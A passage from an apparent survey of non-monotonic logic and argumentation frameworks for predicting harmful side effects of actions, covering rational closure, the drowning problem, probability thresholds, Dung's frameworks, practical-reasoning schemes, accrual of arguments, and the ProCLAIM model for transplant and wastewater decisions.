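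- Reflexivity: `a |~ a`. The agent accepts its own premises.
- Left logical equivalence: if `a` and `b` are logically equivalent and `a |~ c`, then `b |~ c`. The wording of the premises makes no difference.
- Right weakening: if `a |~ b` and `b` logically implies `c`, then `a |~ c`. An agent that predicts the death of trout and perch also predicts the death of trout.
- Cut: if `a |~ b` and `a ∧ b |~ c`, then `a |~ c`. The agent may use a conclusion it has drawn as a premise for the next one.
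- Cautious monotony: if `a |~ b` and `a |~ c`, then `a ∧ b |~ c`. Learning something it already expected does not cost the agent any other conclusion.
- Or: if `a |~ c` and `b |~ c`, then `a ∨ b |~ c`. If a conclusion follows in each of two cases, it follows when the agent knows only that it is in one of them.

Gabbay's three conditions were reflexivity, cut and cautious monotony. Suppose the agent predicts that the discharge will warm the river and lower the oxygen in the water, and an engineer then confirms the warming. Cautious monotony requires the agent to keep predicting low oxygen, since it already expected the warming. Otherwise, its warnings would depend on which of its expectations someone had happened to confirm. Cut requires that the confirmation add no new conclusions either, so a defeater has to be something the agent had not already concluded.

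Default logic fails this test and also fails Or. Suppose a tank holds either solvent or pesticide, and each normally kills fish. An agent that doesn't know which one is in the tank should still predict dead fish if somebody empties it into the river. An agent using default logic can't make this prediction, because it can't derive the prerequisite of either default.

Kraus and colleagues consider the objection that the postulate Or looks wrong if `a |~ c` means "if `a` is all I know, it is sensible to suppose `c`". An agent that knows a sealed tank is full has reason to think that somebody has opened it, and so does an agent that knows the tank is empty. But an agent that knows only that the tank is full or not full has no such reason. They reply that the premise in the first two cases is really "I know that the tank is full" or "I know that it is empty". Once the knowledge is written into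 the premise, Or no longer yields the bad conclusion. The reply seems right, but it makes the rules harder to write, since in practice an agent's premises are always things it knows.

The list omits transitivity, which would allow `a |~ c` whenever `a |~ b` and `b |~ c`. Kraus and colleagues prove that adding it to the postulates other than Or restores full monotonicity. With transitivity, an agent would wrongly conclude that a toxic discharge normally does no damage, because a toxic discharge is a discharge and a discharge normally does no damage. An agent that traces a chain of side effects therefore has to use cut, which requires each step to follow from the initial facts together with the conclusions already drawn. For example, the agent cannot apply the rule that low oxygen normally kills fish to a canal it knows has no fish.

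Passing these six tests is not enough to make an agent's reasoning reliable, or even defeasible. Classical consequence, which is not defeasible, passes all six, and so does the reasoning of an agent with foolish rules.

### Rational monotony

System P protects a conclusion only against facts that the agent expected. Most facts an agent learns are neither expected nor surprising. Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, argue that a reasonable relation must also satisfy rational monotony:

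```
if  a |~ c  and not  a |~ ¬b,  then  a ∧ b |~ c
```

Under rational monotony, an agent keeps a conclusion when it learns a new fact, unless it had expected that fact to be false. For example, an agent predicts that a toxic discharge will do damage, then learns that the discharge will happen at night. If it had no expectation about the time of day, it still predicts damage. Without this postulate, a trivial detail could make the agent withdraw its warning. Lehmann and Magidor call a relation rational if it satisfies system P and rational monotony.

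The postulate is more controversial than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample by Robert Stalnaker about the nationalities of three composers, which can be adapted to three tanks. By default, an agent assumes that tank 1 holds rinse water and that tanks 2 and 3 hold solvent. It then learns from a good source that tanks 1 and 2 hold the same liquid, so it suspends judgement about both. It still concludes that tank 3 holds solvent and that emptying it would do damage, but it no longer has grounds to deny that tanks 1 and 3 hold the same liquid. If it now learns that they do, all three must hold the same liquid, and in Stalnaker's judgement the agent should suspend its view of tank 3 too. The agent would then have dropped a prediction of harm after learning a fact that it had not expected to be false.

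The strength of Stalnaker's objection to rational monotony depends on whether an agent may count exceptions. If all three tanks hold solvent, only the presumption about tank 1 is wrong, whereas if all three hold rinse water, two presumptions are wrong. An agent that prefers fewer exceptions therefore keeps its prediction, in line with rational monotony. Anyone who thinks such counting is unjustified will side with Stalnaker.

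### The most normal cases

Preferential models interpret the postulates by making precise the idea of truth in the most normal situations. A model consists of states, each a complete way things could be, and an ordering in which some states are more normal than others. The relation `a |~ c` holds if and only if `c` is true in all the most normal of the states in which `a` is true. For infinite models, a technical condition called smoothness ensures that the search for more normal states comes to an end.

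Cautious monotony holds under this account. If `b` is true in all the most normal `a`-states, adding `b` to the premises leaves the same states as the most normal ones, so everything that followed from `a` still follows. Kraus and colleagues prove that a relation satisfies system P if and only if some preferential model defines it.

Rational monotony requires a stricter ordering, which ranked models provide. Each state in a ranked model has a level, and one state is more normal than another exactly when its level is lower. If `b` is true in some of the most normal `a`-states, then the most normal states with both `a` and `b` are among the most normal `a`-states, so the agent can still draw every conclusion it drew from `a` when it reasons from `a` and `b` together. Lehmann and Magidor prove that the rational relations are exactly those that ranked models define.

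None of the results so far resolves Hanks and McDermott's objection that someone has to justify the ordering for each kind of problem. The theorems apply to any ordering, including one that ranks poisoned rivers as the most normal kind of river.

### Computing an ordering from the rules

Lehmann and Magidor (1992) derive the ordering from the rules themselves. They write rules and conclusions in the same notation, in which `discharge |~ ¬damage` means that a discharge normally does no damage. They then ask which other statements of this form should follow from a given set of rules.

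Accepting only what holds in every preferential model of the rules, which is the same as what system P can prove from them, is too cautious. For example, the rule that a toxic discharge normally does damage doesn't imply that a toxic discharge at night normally does damage, because in some models night-time discharges are abnormal and harmless. Considering only ranked models does not help, because Lehmann and Magidor prove that the same conclusions hold in all of those. Their solution, rational closure, chooses a single ranked model, the one in which every situation is as normal as the rules permit. Judea Pearl defined the same relation under the name system Z.

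Suppose the factory's agent has three rules:

```
discharge                           |~  ¬damage
discharge ∧ toxic                   |~  damage
discharge ∧ toxic ∧ pre-treatment   |~  ¬damage
```

To find the ranks, the agent temporarily treats the rules as strict and checks whether each rule's condition could be true without breaking any of them. A discharge can occur without breaking a rule if it is not toxic and does no damage, so the general rule has rank 0. A toxic discharge cannot, because the rules would require it both to do damage and to do none. The same is true of a toxic discharge with pre-treatment.

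The agent sets the general rule aside and repeats the question with the other two. A toxic discharge without pre-treatment can now do damage without breaking either rule, so the toxic-load rule has rank 1. With pre-treatment, the two rules still contradict each other, so the pre-treatment rule is left for the last round. No other rule remains to conflict with it, so it has rank 2.

Any description of a case has a rank too, which is the number of times the agent has to set rules aside before the description is possible. A conclusion follows by rational closure when the premises have a lower rank than the premises combined with the denial of the conclusion. This means the agent accepts a conclusion if making it false would take a stranger situation than the premises alone require.

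| Premises | Conclusion | Rank of premises | Rank with conclusion false | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discharge | no damage | 0 | 1 | yes |
| discharge, toxic load | damage | 1 | 2 | yes |
| discharge, toxic load, pre-treatment | damage | 2 | 2 | no |
| discharge, toxic load, pre-treatment | no damage | 2 | 3 | yes |
| discharge, toxic load, at night | damage | 1 | 2 | yes |

The agent predicts damage when it learns of the toxic load and withdraws the prediction when somebody proposes pre-treatment, a complementary action. The irrelevant news that the discharge will happen at night does not change the prediction. The more specific rules take precedence because the ranking procedure classifies them as exceptions, so nobody had to write down the order of precedence. This partly answers Hanks and McDermott.

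The rules also have consequences that their author may not have foreseen. A discharge normally does no damage under the general rule, but a toxic discharge normally does under the toxic-load rule. System P is enough to infer from these that a discharge is normally not toxic. An agent that knows nothing about the load will therefore presume that it is safe, although nobody told it how often loads are toxic. This inference is reasonable if the general rule is true, but the rule may well be false in a factory that handles poisons.

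Rational closure adds a stranger inference, in which an agent that finds the river damaged concludes that there was no discharge. This follows because damage to the river has rank 0 and damage together with a discharge has rank 1. Lehmann and Magidor note the parallel inference that things that don't fly are normally not birds. Such reasoning may be acceptable for birds, but it is unsuitable for investigating pollution.

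### How a second side effect is lost

Now add the rule that a discharge normally warms the river:

```
discharge  |~  warming
```

A discharge has rank 0, and from a discharge alone the agent predicts warming. Once it learns that the discharge is toxic, it drops that prediction. A toxic discharge has rank 1, and so does a toxic discharge that leaves the river cold, because the agent has already set the warming rule aside by that round. The agent therefore draws no conclusion about the river's temperature, and it has lost a warning about heat while gaining one about poison. Pre-treatment removes the damage that caused the problem but doesn't restore the lost warning.

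This is the drowning problem, in which a case that is exceptional in one respect loses the normal conclusions in every other respect. Pearl called this form of it the blocking of property inheritance. Lehmann and Magidor discuss it with an example that Pearl sent them. If most Swedes are tall and fair, should we expect Jon, a short Swede, to be fair? Nothing follows about his hair under rational closure.

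They defend this result. If the agent makes no prediction about whether toxic discharges warm the river, and it turns out that they do, the rule writer can add a rule. But if the agent predicts warming, and it turns out that only half of toxic discharges cause any, the rule writer can't remove the prediction by adding a rule, because "a toxic discharge normally does not warm the river" would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing consensus that the problem should not be "solved". The reason it gives is that if a bird can't fly, we should also doubt that it has strong forelimb muscles, even though birds normally do, since strength and flight are probably connected.

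This defence is weaker for side effects than for Swedes. To recover the conclusion about warming, the author of the rules has to notice that two are missing, one for toxic discharges and another for toxic discharges with pre-treatment, and add them. The argument about connected properties also doesn't justify every lost conclusion. Suppose that work at night normally disturbs the neighbours. When the agent learns that tonight's discharge is toxic, it stops predicting the disturbance, though the toxicity has nothing to do with the noise. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* makes this point about yellow penguins, which are exceptional birds but, as far as anyone knows, not exceptional yellow things.

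The problem also affects recent work on actions. *Towards Defeasible Reasoning about Actions and Their Effects* (Haldimann, Šimkus and Meyer, 2026) extends rational closure to rules about what an action typically brings about, and ranks transitions between situations instead of the situations themselves. One of its examples has three rules: pushing a switch normally turns on the light, pushing it when the fuse is blown normally doesn't, and pushing it with dirty hands normally leaves the button dirty. Under the paper's definitions, an agent with dirty hands predicts a dirty button as long as the fuse works. If the fuse is blown, every outcome breaks some rule, the ranks no longer distinguish a dirty button from a clean one, and the agent no longer predicts the side effect. The paper also defines a finer relation based on system W, one of several proposed repairs.

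The best known repair is lexicographic closure, which Lehmann presented in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*. It compares situations by how many rules they break at each rank, and gives priority to the more specific rules. Every normal toxic discharge breaks the rule that discharges do no damage. One that also leaves the river cold breaks the warming rule as well, so it is less normal, and the agent predicts warming again. Other repairs include:

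- conditional entailment, by Hector Geffner and Pearl, which compares situations by the sets of rules they satisfy
- maximum entropy, which picks the least committal probability function that respects the rules
- MP-closure, which *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) places between rational closure and lexicographic closure in strength
- system W, which preserves the inference that penguins have wings, as *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) shows.

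The conclusions of lexicographic closure depend on how the rules are divided up. If a single rule states that a discharge normally does no damage and warms the river, a toxic discharge violates that rule whether or not it warms the river, so lexicographic closure again fails to predict warming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same sensitivity in conditional entailment and maximum entropy.

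A more serious difficulty for an agent concerned with harm may be that a repair restores predictions of safety along with predictions of harm. Suppose that a discharge normally leaves the drinking-water intake clean. An agent using lexicographic closure concludes that a *toxic* discharge leaves it clean too, while one using rational closure at least draws no conclusion. A cautious designer would probably want exceptional cases to inherit the harms of normal ones and not their safety, but these relations don't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The agent could instead keep rational closure and list every prediction that an exception has removed, so that somebody can check each one.

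### Thresholds and small probabilities

The agent could instead use probabilities and conclude `c` from `a` whenever the probability of `c` given `a` is at least 95%. This relation is defeasible, since new information can lower a probability, and the number has a clear meaning.

The difficulty is with conjunctions. Suppose a discharge could do ten independent kinds of harm, and the factory has a 95% chance of avoiding each. The agent concludes separately for each harm that the factory will avoid it. But the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent that conjoins its conclusions would declare the discharge harmless despite an approximately 40% chance of harm. If the harms are not independent, the chance of avoiding all ten could be anything from 50% to 95%.

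System P allows this step because its postulates imply the And rule, which derives `a |~ b ∧ c` from `a |~ b` and `a |~ c`. By cautious monotony, `a ∧ b |~ c`. Since `a ∧ b ∧ c` logically implies `b ∧ c`, cut gives `a ∧ b |~ b ∧ c`, and a second cut gives `a |~ b ∧ c`. An agent with a fixed threshold therefore can't give up And and keep all the postulates.

Kraus and colleagues point out that a probability threshold violates both cut and cautious monotony. With cut, two steps at 95% may leave a conclusion at about 90%. For cautious monotony, suppose that 95 of 100 discharges foam and five are harmful, and that all five harmful ones foam. With a 95% threshold, the agent expects a discharge to foam and to be harmless. When it learns that the discharge foams, as expected, the chance that it is harmless falls to 90 in 95, or 94.7%, and the agent drops that conclusion.

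Ernest Adams had already worked out a reply in his 1975 book *The Logic of Conditionals*. He required that the conclusion can be made as probable as anyone likes by making the premises probable enough, rather than fixing a threshold. For every ε greater than 0, there must be a δ greater than 0 such that if each rule has a conditional probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has a conditional probability of at least 1 − ε. The And rule passes this test. With ten harms, δ = ε/10 is enough, so if the factory has a 99.5% chance of avoiding each harm, it has at least a 95% chance of avoiding all ten.

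For any finite and probabilistically consistent set of rules, system P proves exactly the conclusions that pass Adams's test. Lehmann and Magidor's proof also gives ranks a probabilistic meaning by making each level of a ranked model ε times as probable as the level below it, then letting ε shrink towards zero. The total probability of any finite number of exceptions then shrinks towards zero too, so the agent may combine its conclusions freely.

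The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an arbitrary bird's probability of being able to fly is nowhere near infinitely close to 1, and compares the theory to physics with frictionless planes. Adams's result shows that And is safe for nearly certain rules, but the factory's rules are only 95% reliable. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* takes a more practical approach. It attaches explicit bounds to the rules and calculates how the bounds weaken at each step of an inference. *A Symbolic Approach to Reasoning with Linguistic Quantifiers* (2013) does something similar for rules of the form "most A's are B's".

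An agent with many small risks to consider therefore needs numerical probabilities, or at least a limit on how many reassuring conclusions it may combine. It also needs a measure of severity, which neither ranks nor thresholds provide. A 5% chance of warming the river may be acceptable even though a 5% chance of poisoning a town is not.

### What the inferences cost

Inference time also matters when an agent has to answer before somebody opens the valve. Researchers usually measure the difficulty of inference against satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of truth values makes a propositional formula true. No known method solves it quickly in every case.

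Reasoning in default logic is harder. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2008), in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, recount Gottlob's 1992 results for propositional theories. Deciding whether an extension exists, or whether a sentence belongs to at least one, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether a sentence belongs to every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Roughly, the agent has to search through many candidate extensions, and checking each one involves problems as hard as satisfiability.

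With `n` rules, rational closure takes at most about `n` rounds of satisfiability tests, with at most `n + 1` formulas to test in each, so the number of tests grows with the square of `n`. For 1,000 rules, that is on the order of a million tests. If the agent works out the ranks of the rules in advance, the number of tests for each question grows only in proportion to `n`. This suits an agent whose background theory stays the same while the cases change.

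If every rule is in Horn form, a restricted form, each test takes polynomial time, and so does the whole computation. The three rules about damage and the warming rule are all in this form. By contrast, lexicographic closure may have to consider exponentially many combinations of rules, according to *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies* (2018), and *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) gives its complexity as Pᴺᴾ-complete. That is still thought to be easier than default logic.

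All these figures are for propositional rules, which treat "the discharge is toxic" as a single unit. A rule about every discharge into every river needs variables and quantifiers, and Lehmann and Magidor warn that extending their results to a language with these is not easy. Pollock's objection about checks that never end also applies to such a language.

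## Arguments for and against a proposed action, 1995 to 2007

When people disagree about whether an action is safe, one person usually gives a reason to go ahead, another predicts a harm, and the first replies that the harm will not occur. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, turned this pattern into a method for drawing defeasible conclusions. The agent builds arguments from its premises, works out which arguments attack which, and accepts any conclusion for which it can defend an argument. Unlike in rational closure, the agent doesn't have to rank situations by how normal they are.

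### Attack and defence

Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if, for each of its attackers, some member of the set attacks that attacker.
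- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and each of its members is acceptable with respect to it.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

A framework can have several preferred extensions, but it has only one grounded extension, which is more cautious. Let `F(E)` be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to `E`. If there are finitely many arguments, the agent can find the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying `F` until nothing changes. Suppose that Z attacks Y and Y attacks X:

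```
Z → Y → X

F(∅)      = {Z}
F({Z})    = {X, Z}
F({X, Z}) = {X, Z}
```

Nothing attacks Z, so the agent accepts it first. Z attacks Y, the only attacker of X, so the agent accepts X next. The agent never accepts Y, because nothing defends Y against Z. The grounded extension is {X, Z}.

X could be an argument for an operation, Y a prediction that the operation will do harm, and Z a reason why the harm will not occur. Before the agent thinks of Z, the grounded extension is {Y} and the agent rejects X. Once Z is added, the agent accepts X, but a further argument attacking Z would lead the agent to reject X again.

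If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension contains neither, and there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of them. An agent's warnings can depend on which kind of extension it uses. Suppose a tank holds solvent according to one laboratory report and pesticide according to another. The reports attack each other, and both attack the argument that the tank holds only water, which in turn attacks a warning against emptying the tank into the river. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and an agent that uses it gives no warning. But the warning belongs to both preferred extensions, because the tank holds something toxic whichever report is right. An agent that accepts only the arguments that are in every preferred extension therefore gives the warning, which seems the better policy here.

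### Matching the earlier logics

Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, gives the general recipe for turning a framework into a consequence relation:

```
Δ |~(a,s) α   iff   α is the claim of an a-justified argument under semantics s
```

`Δ` is everything the agent starts from, which for side effects is `Γ ∪ C ∪ A`. The semantics `s` is the kind of extension, which may be grounded, preferred or stable. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The parameter `a` is "sceptically" or "credulously".

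Dung and later researchers proved that several established non-monotonic logics are special cases. For each such logic L, with consequence relation `|~L`,

```
for some a and s:   Δ |~L α   iff   Δ |~(a,s) α
```

Modgil's list includes Reiter's default logic, logic programming, Pollock's defeasible logic and two systems by Gerhard Brewka. Pollock had sorted arguments into levels, where an argument is in the next level if no argument in the current level attacks it. Dung showed that if each argument has finitely many attackers, the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that are in every level from some level onwards.

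For default logic, Dung represents an argument as a conclusion together with the justifications its defaults rely on. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's justifications. In the transplant case, the default `infectedDonor ∧ transplant : harm / harm` produces an argument for `harm` that relies on `harm` being consistent. If the agent knows for certain that an infected patient is not harmed, it also has an argument for `¬harm` that relies on no justification. This argument attacks the argument for `harm`, and no argument can attack it. Reiter's extensions correspond to the stable extensions of this framework.

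The translation also suggests a way to limit the effect of a faulty default. The conclusion of the default `: ¬a / a` contradicts its own justification, and adding this default to the transplant theory would leave the theory with no extension, even though `a` has nothing to do with transplants. In Dung's framework, the default produces an argument that attacks itself. Preferred extensions leave this argument out and keep the rest, so one faulty rule doesn't stop the agent from predicting an unrelated harm.

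Rewriting a logic as a system of arguments does not otherwise improve its conclusions. Default logic violates cautious monotony, so sceptical inference over the corresponding stable extensions does too.

### Preferences between arguments

If the rule about infected patients is only a default, the argument that the transplant does harm and the argument that it does none attack each other, so neither belongs to the grounded extension. A preference can resolve such a conflict. On Modgil's account, an attack succeeds only if the agent does not strictly prefer the attacked argument to its attacker. Suppose the agent strictly prefers the argument that the transplant does no harm, because its information about infected patients is more specific. Then only that argument's attack succeeds, and the grounded extension contains the conclusion that the transplant does no harm.

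Preferences may also reflect the reliability of sources, the certainty of premises, legal precedence or the values that an action serves. In *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, Bench-Capon and Prakken follow Pollock in distinguishing a rebuttal, which supports the opposite conclusion, from an undercutter, which gives a reason why an inference does not apply in the case at hand. Preferences decide only rebuttals, so news that the donor has antibodies but no detectable virus undercuts the inference from a positive antibody test to infection of the patient, however strongly the agent prefers the original argument.

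### From predicting effects to recommending actions

An agent that predicts a side effect still has to decide whether to act. Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed this kind of reasoning as the practical syllogism: I want a certain result, this action would achieve it, so I should do it. The conclusion can be wrong even when the premises are true, for example because the action has a terrible side effect.

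The philosopher Douglas Walton responded in 1996 by treating the syllogism as an argument scheme, a template that supports its conclusion only presumptively. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, start from his scheme for sufficient conditions:

- An agent has a certain goal.
- An action is sufficient to achieve the goal.
- Therefore the agent ought to perform the action.

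Walton attached four critical questions to the argument for acting: whether the agent could achieve the goal in another way, whether the action is possible, whether the agent has other goals to consider, and whether the action has other consequences to consider. Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, word the last question as whether the action will have undesirable side effects. An unfavourable answer to a critical question is a defeater for the recommendation or, in Dung's terms, an argument that attacks the argument for acting.

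Atkinson and colleagues found the word "goal" in Walton's scheme ambiguous. If someone takes the 1.30 train to London to see a friend who is about to move to Australia, the goal might be to be in London, to see the friend or to keep up the friendship. Another way of getting to London would achieve the first goal, meeting at the airport would achieve the second, and a phone call might achieve the third. An agent that wants to avoid a side effect therefore has more alternatives when it states its reason for acting more fully. Their own scheme has five parts: in certain circumstances, the agent should perform an action, which leads to new circumstances, which realise a goal, which promotes a value.

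The number of critical questions rises to sixteen.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the premises | 4 | Would the action have the stated consequences? |
| Alternatives | 3 | Could another action achieve the same goal? |
| Side effects | 3 | Does the action have a side effect that sets back another value? |
| Interference with other actions | 1 | Does the action rule out something else worth doing? |
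| Possibility and legitimacy | 5 | Is the action possible? |

One of the three questions about side effects is whether a side effect harms the value the action is meant to promote, as when a transplant meant to improve a patient's health infects the patient. Another is whether a side effect harms a different value, such as the hospital's budget. The third is whether the action has good side effects, which may give someone who rejects the original reason a different reason to perform the same action.

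Modgil reports that general schemes and questions are often too generic to guide people composing arguments, and ProCLAIM replaces them with six schemes specific to safety.

### What counts as a harmful side effect

In the 2006 definition, an action has a harmful side effect if the state after it satisfies some "goal", other than the intended one, that counts against a value. With `s'` for the state after the action, `h` for the goal and `v` for the value:

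```
s' ⊨ h   and   value(h) = ⟨v, −⟩
```

This definition leaves out the state before the action. If `h` is "the patient has hepatitis C", then under it the transplant has a harmful side effect even for a patient who already had the virus.

A later version removes the problem by attaching harm to the change between two states. In *Argumentation Schemes*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson define a function that labels each transition from a state `s` to a state `s'` as promoting a value, setting it back or leaving it unaffected. The infection need not count as setting back the infected patient's health, because the patient already had it before the operation. The function can still fail to label the operation as harmful to a patient who would have recovered without it.

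In this version, the new state depends on what all the agents do together. Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply it to two diabetics, Hal and Carla, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. Hal has lost his insulin and will die unless he takes Carla's without permission. The first argument is that he should take it to save his life. A second attacks the first on the ground that Carla will then die, since she has no money to replace the insulin. A third attacks the second on the ground that Carla does have money. This is again a chain of three arguments, and the last introduces a fact that defeats the prediction of harm. But only Carla knows whether she has money, so Hal may have to decide without knowing this.

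Chorley and colleagues let an agent estimate what others will do. If the other agent also has a reason to avoid the bad outcome, and no stronger reason to bring it about, the first agent may discount the risk. That is reasonable when the other agent is rational and able to act, but a patient under anaesthetic, for example, can't take precautions. If the questions defeat every argument for a beneficial action, the agent looks for the action that does the least damage. It can't refrain from acting, because doing nothing is also an action with consequences.

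Reasoning in these models is more precise but somewhat less defeasible. The designer specifies which state results from every permitted combination of actions, so an agent that knows the current state and everyone's actions can determine the side effects. The agent may be wrong about the state or the other agents, but it cannot learn of an effect that the designer left out.

### Aspirin and a second drug

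*Argumentation for Decision Support*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil, applies the questions to a patient at risk from blood clots. The medical details are only illustrative. Three drugs could prevent the clots, and the argument for each attacks the arguments for the other two. Aspirin is the preferred drug under local policy, so the arguments for the other two drugs no longer count as attacks on the argument for aspirin.

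However, the patient has a history of gastritis, and aspirin could cause an ulcer, which is an argument against prescribing it. The alternatives have problems too. Clopidogrel exceeds the budget, and streptokinase has only a 30% chance of working in a 72-year-old patient, while the hospital requires more than 75%. The system then looks for a way to answer the ulcer objection and finds a complementary action, prescribing a second drug that reduces stomach acid. The argument for this drug attacks the ulcer argument, which had attacked the argument for aspirin, so the agent can recommend aspirin again. It still has to check the second drug for side effects.

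Each argument in this system promotes a value, and an attack fails if the hospital ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's. If the hospital ranks effectiveness above safety and has no second drug to offer, the ulcer objection no longer defeats the argument for aspirin, but nothing defeats the objection either. The agent therefore accepts both that it should prescribe aspirin and that it should not. This could be read as a harm that the agent recognises and considers worth risking, although that interpretation is not part of the formalism.

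Such rankings are suited to deciding whether a harm is worth accepting. They should not be used to predict whether the harm will happen, or an agent could dismiss the risk of an ulcer because it badly wanted to prescribe aspirin. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney make the underlying point that people can choose their goals and actions, but are less free to choose their beliefs, which are constrained by how the world is.

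### Weighing side effects together

An agent that uses critical questions considers side effects one at a time, which can be misleading. Suppose a drug's benefit outweighs the nausea and the dizziness it causes when each is considered alone, but not both together. An agent that compares each side effect with the benefit separately will dismiss both and prescribe the drug. A similar problem arose with probabilities in the example of the ten small risks of a wastewater discharge.

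Bench-Capon and Prakken therefore combine all the reasons for an action, and all the reasons against it, before comparing them. This combination is called accrual. They obtain the individual reasons from two defeasible rules, in which `D` means that the agent desires something and `⇒` means "normally brings about":

```
a ∧ r ⇒ p,    D p,  r   so presumably   D a
a ∧ r ⇒ ¬p,   D p,  r   so presumably   ¬D a
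```

An agent has a reason to want action `a` in circumstances `r` if it normally achieves something the agent wants, and a reason not to want `a` if it normally prevents something the agent wants. A harmful side effect is thus the loss of something desired, such as the patient being free of hepatitis C. For simplicity, they assume that no goal is already achieved or already prevented. This excludes a patient who already has hepatitis C, but they suggest that undercutters could handle such cases.

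Their example is a judge who has to choose a sentence.

| Sentence | Goals it promotes | Goals it sets back |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | punishment, deterrence, protection of society | rehabilitation |
| Fine | punishment, deterrence | none |
| Community service | punishment, rehabilitation | deterrence |

If the judge considers rehabilitation more important than deterrence and protection together, community service defeats prison. It also defeats the fine if the judge prefers rehabilitation with some loss of deterrence to deterrence alone. If the judge has no preference, there are two preferred extensions, and the judge has to choose between the two sentences on other grounds.

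The method is for choosing how best to achieve a goal that the agent has already decided to pursue. Bench-Capon and Prakken make punishment outweigh any combination of other values, so no side effect can lead the judge to impose no sentence. This may be acceptable for a judge who has to punish the offender, but an agent deciding whether to operate at all must be able to conclude that every available operation does too much harm. The method also can't yield a fine in addition to community service, because it rules out the fine as an inferior alternative.

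### When two harms weigh less than one

The weight of a combination of reasons can't in general be calculated from the weights of the individual reasons. Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, gives the example of a jogger who dislikes running in heat or in rain, but finds the two together less unpleasant than either alone. Side effects can interact in the same way. If a treatment plan includes one drug that raises blood pressure and another that lowers it, each effect is a reason against the plan, but together they may largely cancel out.

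Bench-Capon and Prakken adopt Prakken's mechanism, which first labels each conclusion with the reason for it. Only unlabelled conclusions can conflict, so "reject the plan, because it raises blood pressure" does not conflict with "accept the plan". A new inference rule then combines the labelled versions of a conclusion to derive the unlabelled one, "reject the plan". The labels are necessary because an argument is normally defeated if any of its parts is defeated. Without them, the argument from the drug's benefit would defeat the argument from nausea, and therefore also the larger argument that includes it.

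Under a second rule, when a set of reasons combines, it undercuts every argument that uses only some of them. Suppose the benefit of the treatment plan outweighs the two effects on blood pressure together, but would not outweigh either alone. Without the second rule, the agent could still reject the plan because of the raised blood pressure alone, even after the combined argument against the plan had been defeated. The rule prevents this as long as both reasons hold.

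If the second drug does not lower this patient's blood pressure, the combined argument fails and no longer undercuts the argument from raised blood pressure. That argument becomes available again, so the agent rejects the plan. The agent now has one fewer harm to consider but a stronger case against acting, which is the right result.

The mechanism determines which combination of side effects the agent weighs, but someone still has to assign the weight. Ten side effects have 1,023 possible combinations, and any of them could matter if some of the predicted effects do not occur. A designer would probably have to assume that harms add up unless they are known to interact. Prakken mentions an earlier proposal of this kind, in which a larger set of reasons is stronger by default. The agent can also count the same harm twice, for example by treating "the patient catches hepatitis C" and "the patient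 has a severe infection" as separate reasons. Prakken's method requires the designer to block such combinations explicitly.

Researchers have disagreed about whether accrual needs a mechanism. According to Verheij, Pollock found it natural to suppose that arguments accrue but then denied that they do. Verheij holds that arguments that fail individually can succeed as a group. Modgil and Bench-Capon treat accrual as reasoning about preferences between sets of arguments. Prakken returned to the subject in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019) with a new model intended to overcome weaknesses in existing ones.

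A further difficulty is that Bench-Capon and Prakken compare actions by the sets of values that each promotes and sets back, so several harms to the same value count only once. If nausea and dizziness both set back "safety", an action that causes both looks no worse than an action that causes one. An agent that has to add up side effects would need to treat each goal as its own value, which the framework allows, as in the sentencing example.

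## ProCLAIM: a formal model for safety-critical decisions, 2005 to 2012

Catalonia was a world leader in transplantation in the mid-2000s, yet its hospitals discarded about 60% of the hearts, 85% of the lungs and 95% of the pancreases of the donors they detected, according to *Using Arguing Agents to increase the Human Organ Pool for Transplantation* (Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues, 2005). A single doctor at the donor's hospital usually judged whether an organ was fit to transplant. If that doctor rejected it, surgeons elsewhere could not argue for it. The paper proposes a different procedure.

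The main example is a lung whose donor smoked and had hepatitis C. Four hospitals each have a possible recipient. The first patient already has hepatitis C, the second is unlikely to survive long without a transplant, the third is in both situations, and the fourth is in neither. The doctors of the first three can argue for accepting the lung, but the fourth patient's doctors can't, so whether the lung is safe depends on who receives it.

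The 2005 system represented these disputes with Dung's argumentation frameworks, in which arguments were only labels, such as "smoking history" and "no COPD" (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways). Someone had to specify by hand which arguments attacked which. A program could then evaluate the arguments, but it could not determine what kind of fact would answer an objection.

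ProCLAIM grew out of this work. Tolchinsky and Cortés (2006) presented it in *ProCLAIM* as a model for monitoring decisions and revising guidelines in safety-critical settings. In its later form, a software mediator shows the participants which kinds of argument they can make next, checks whether each argument they submit is relevant, and evaluates the relevant ones. Tolchinsky (2012) applied the model in *ProCLAIM* to transplants and to discharges of industrial wastewater.

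### From actions to an undesirable goal

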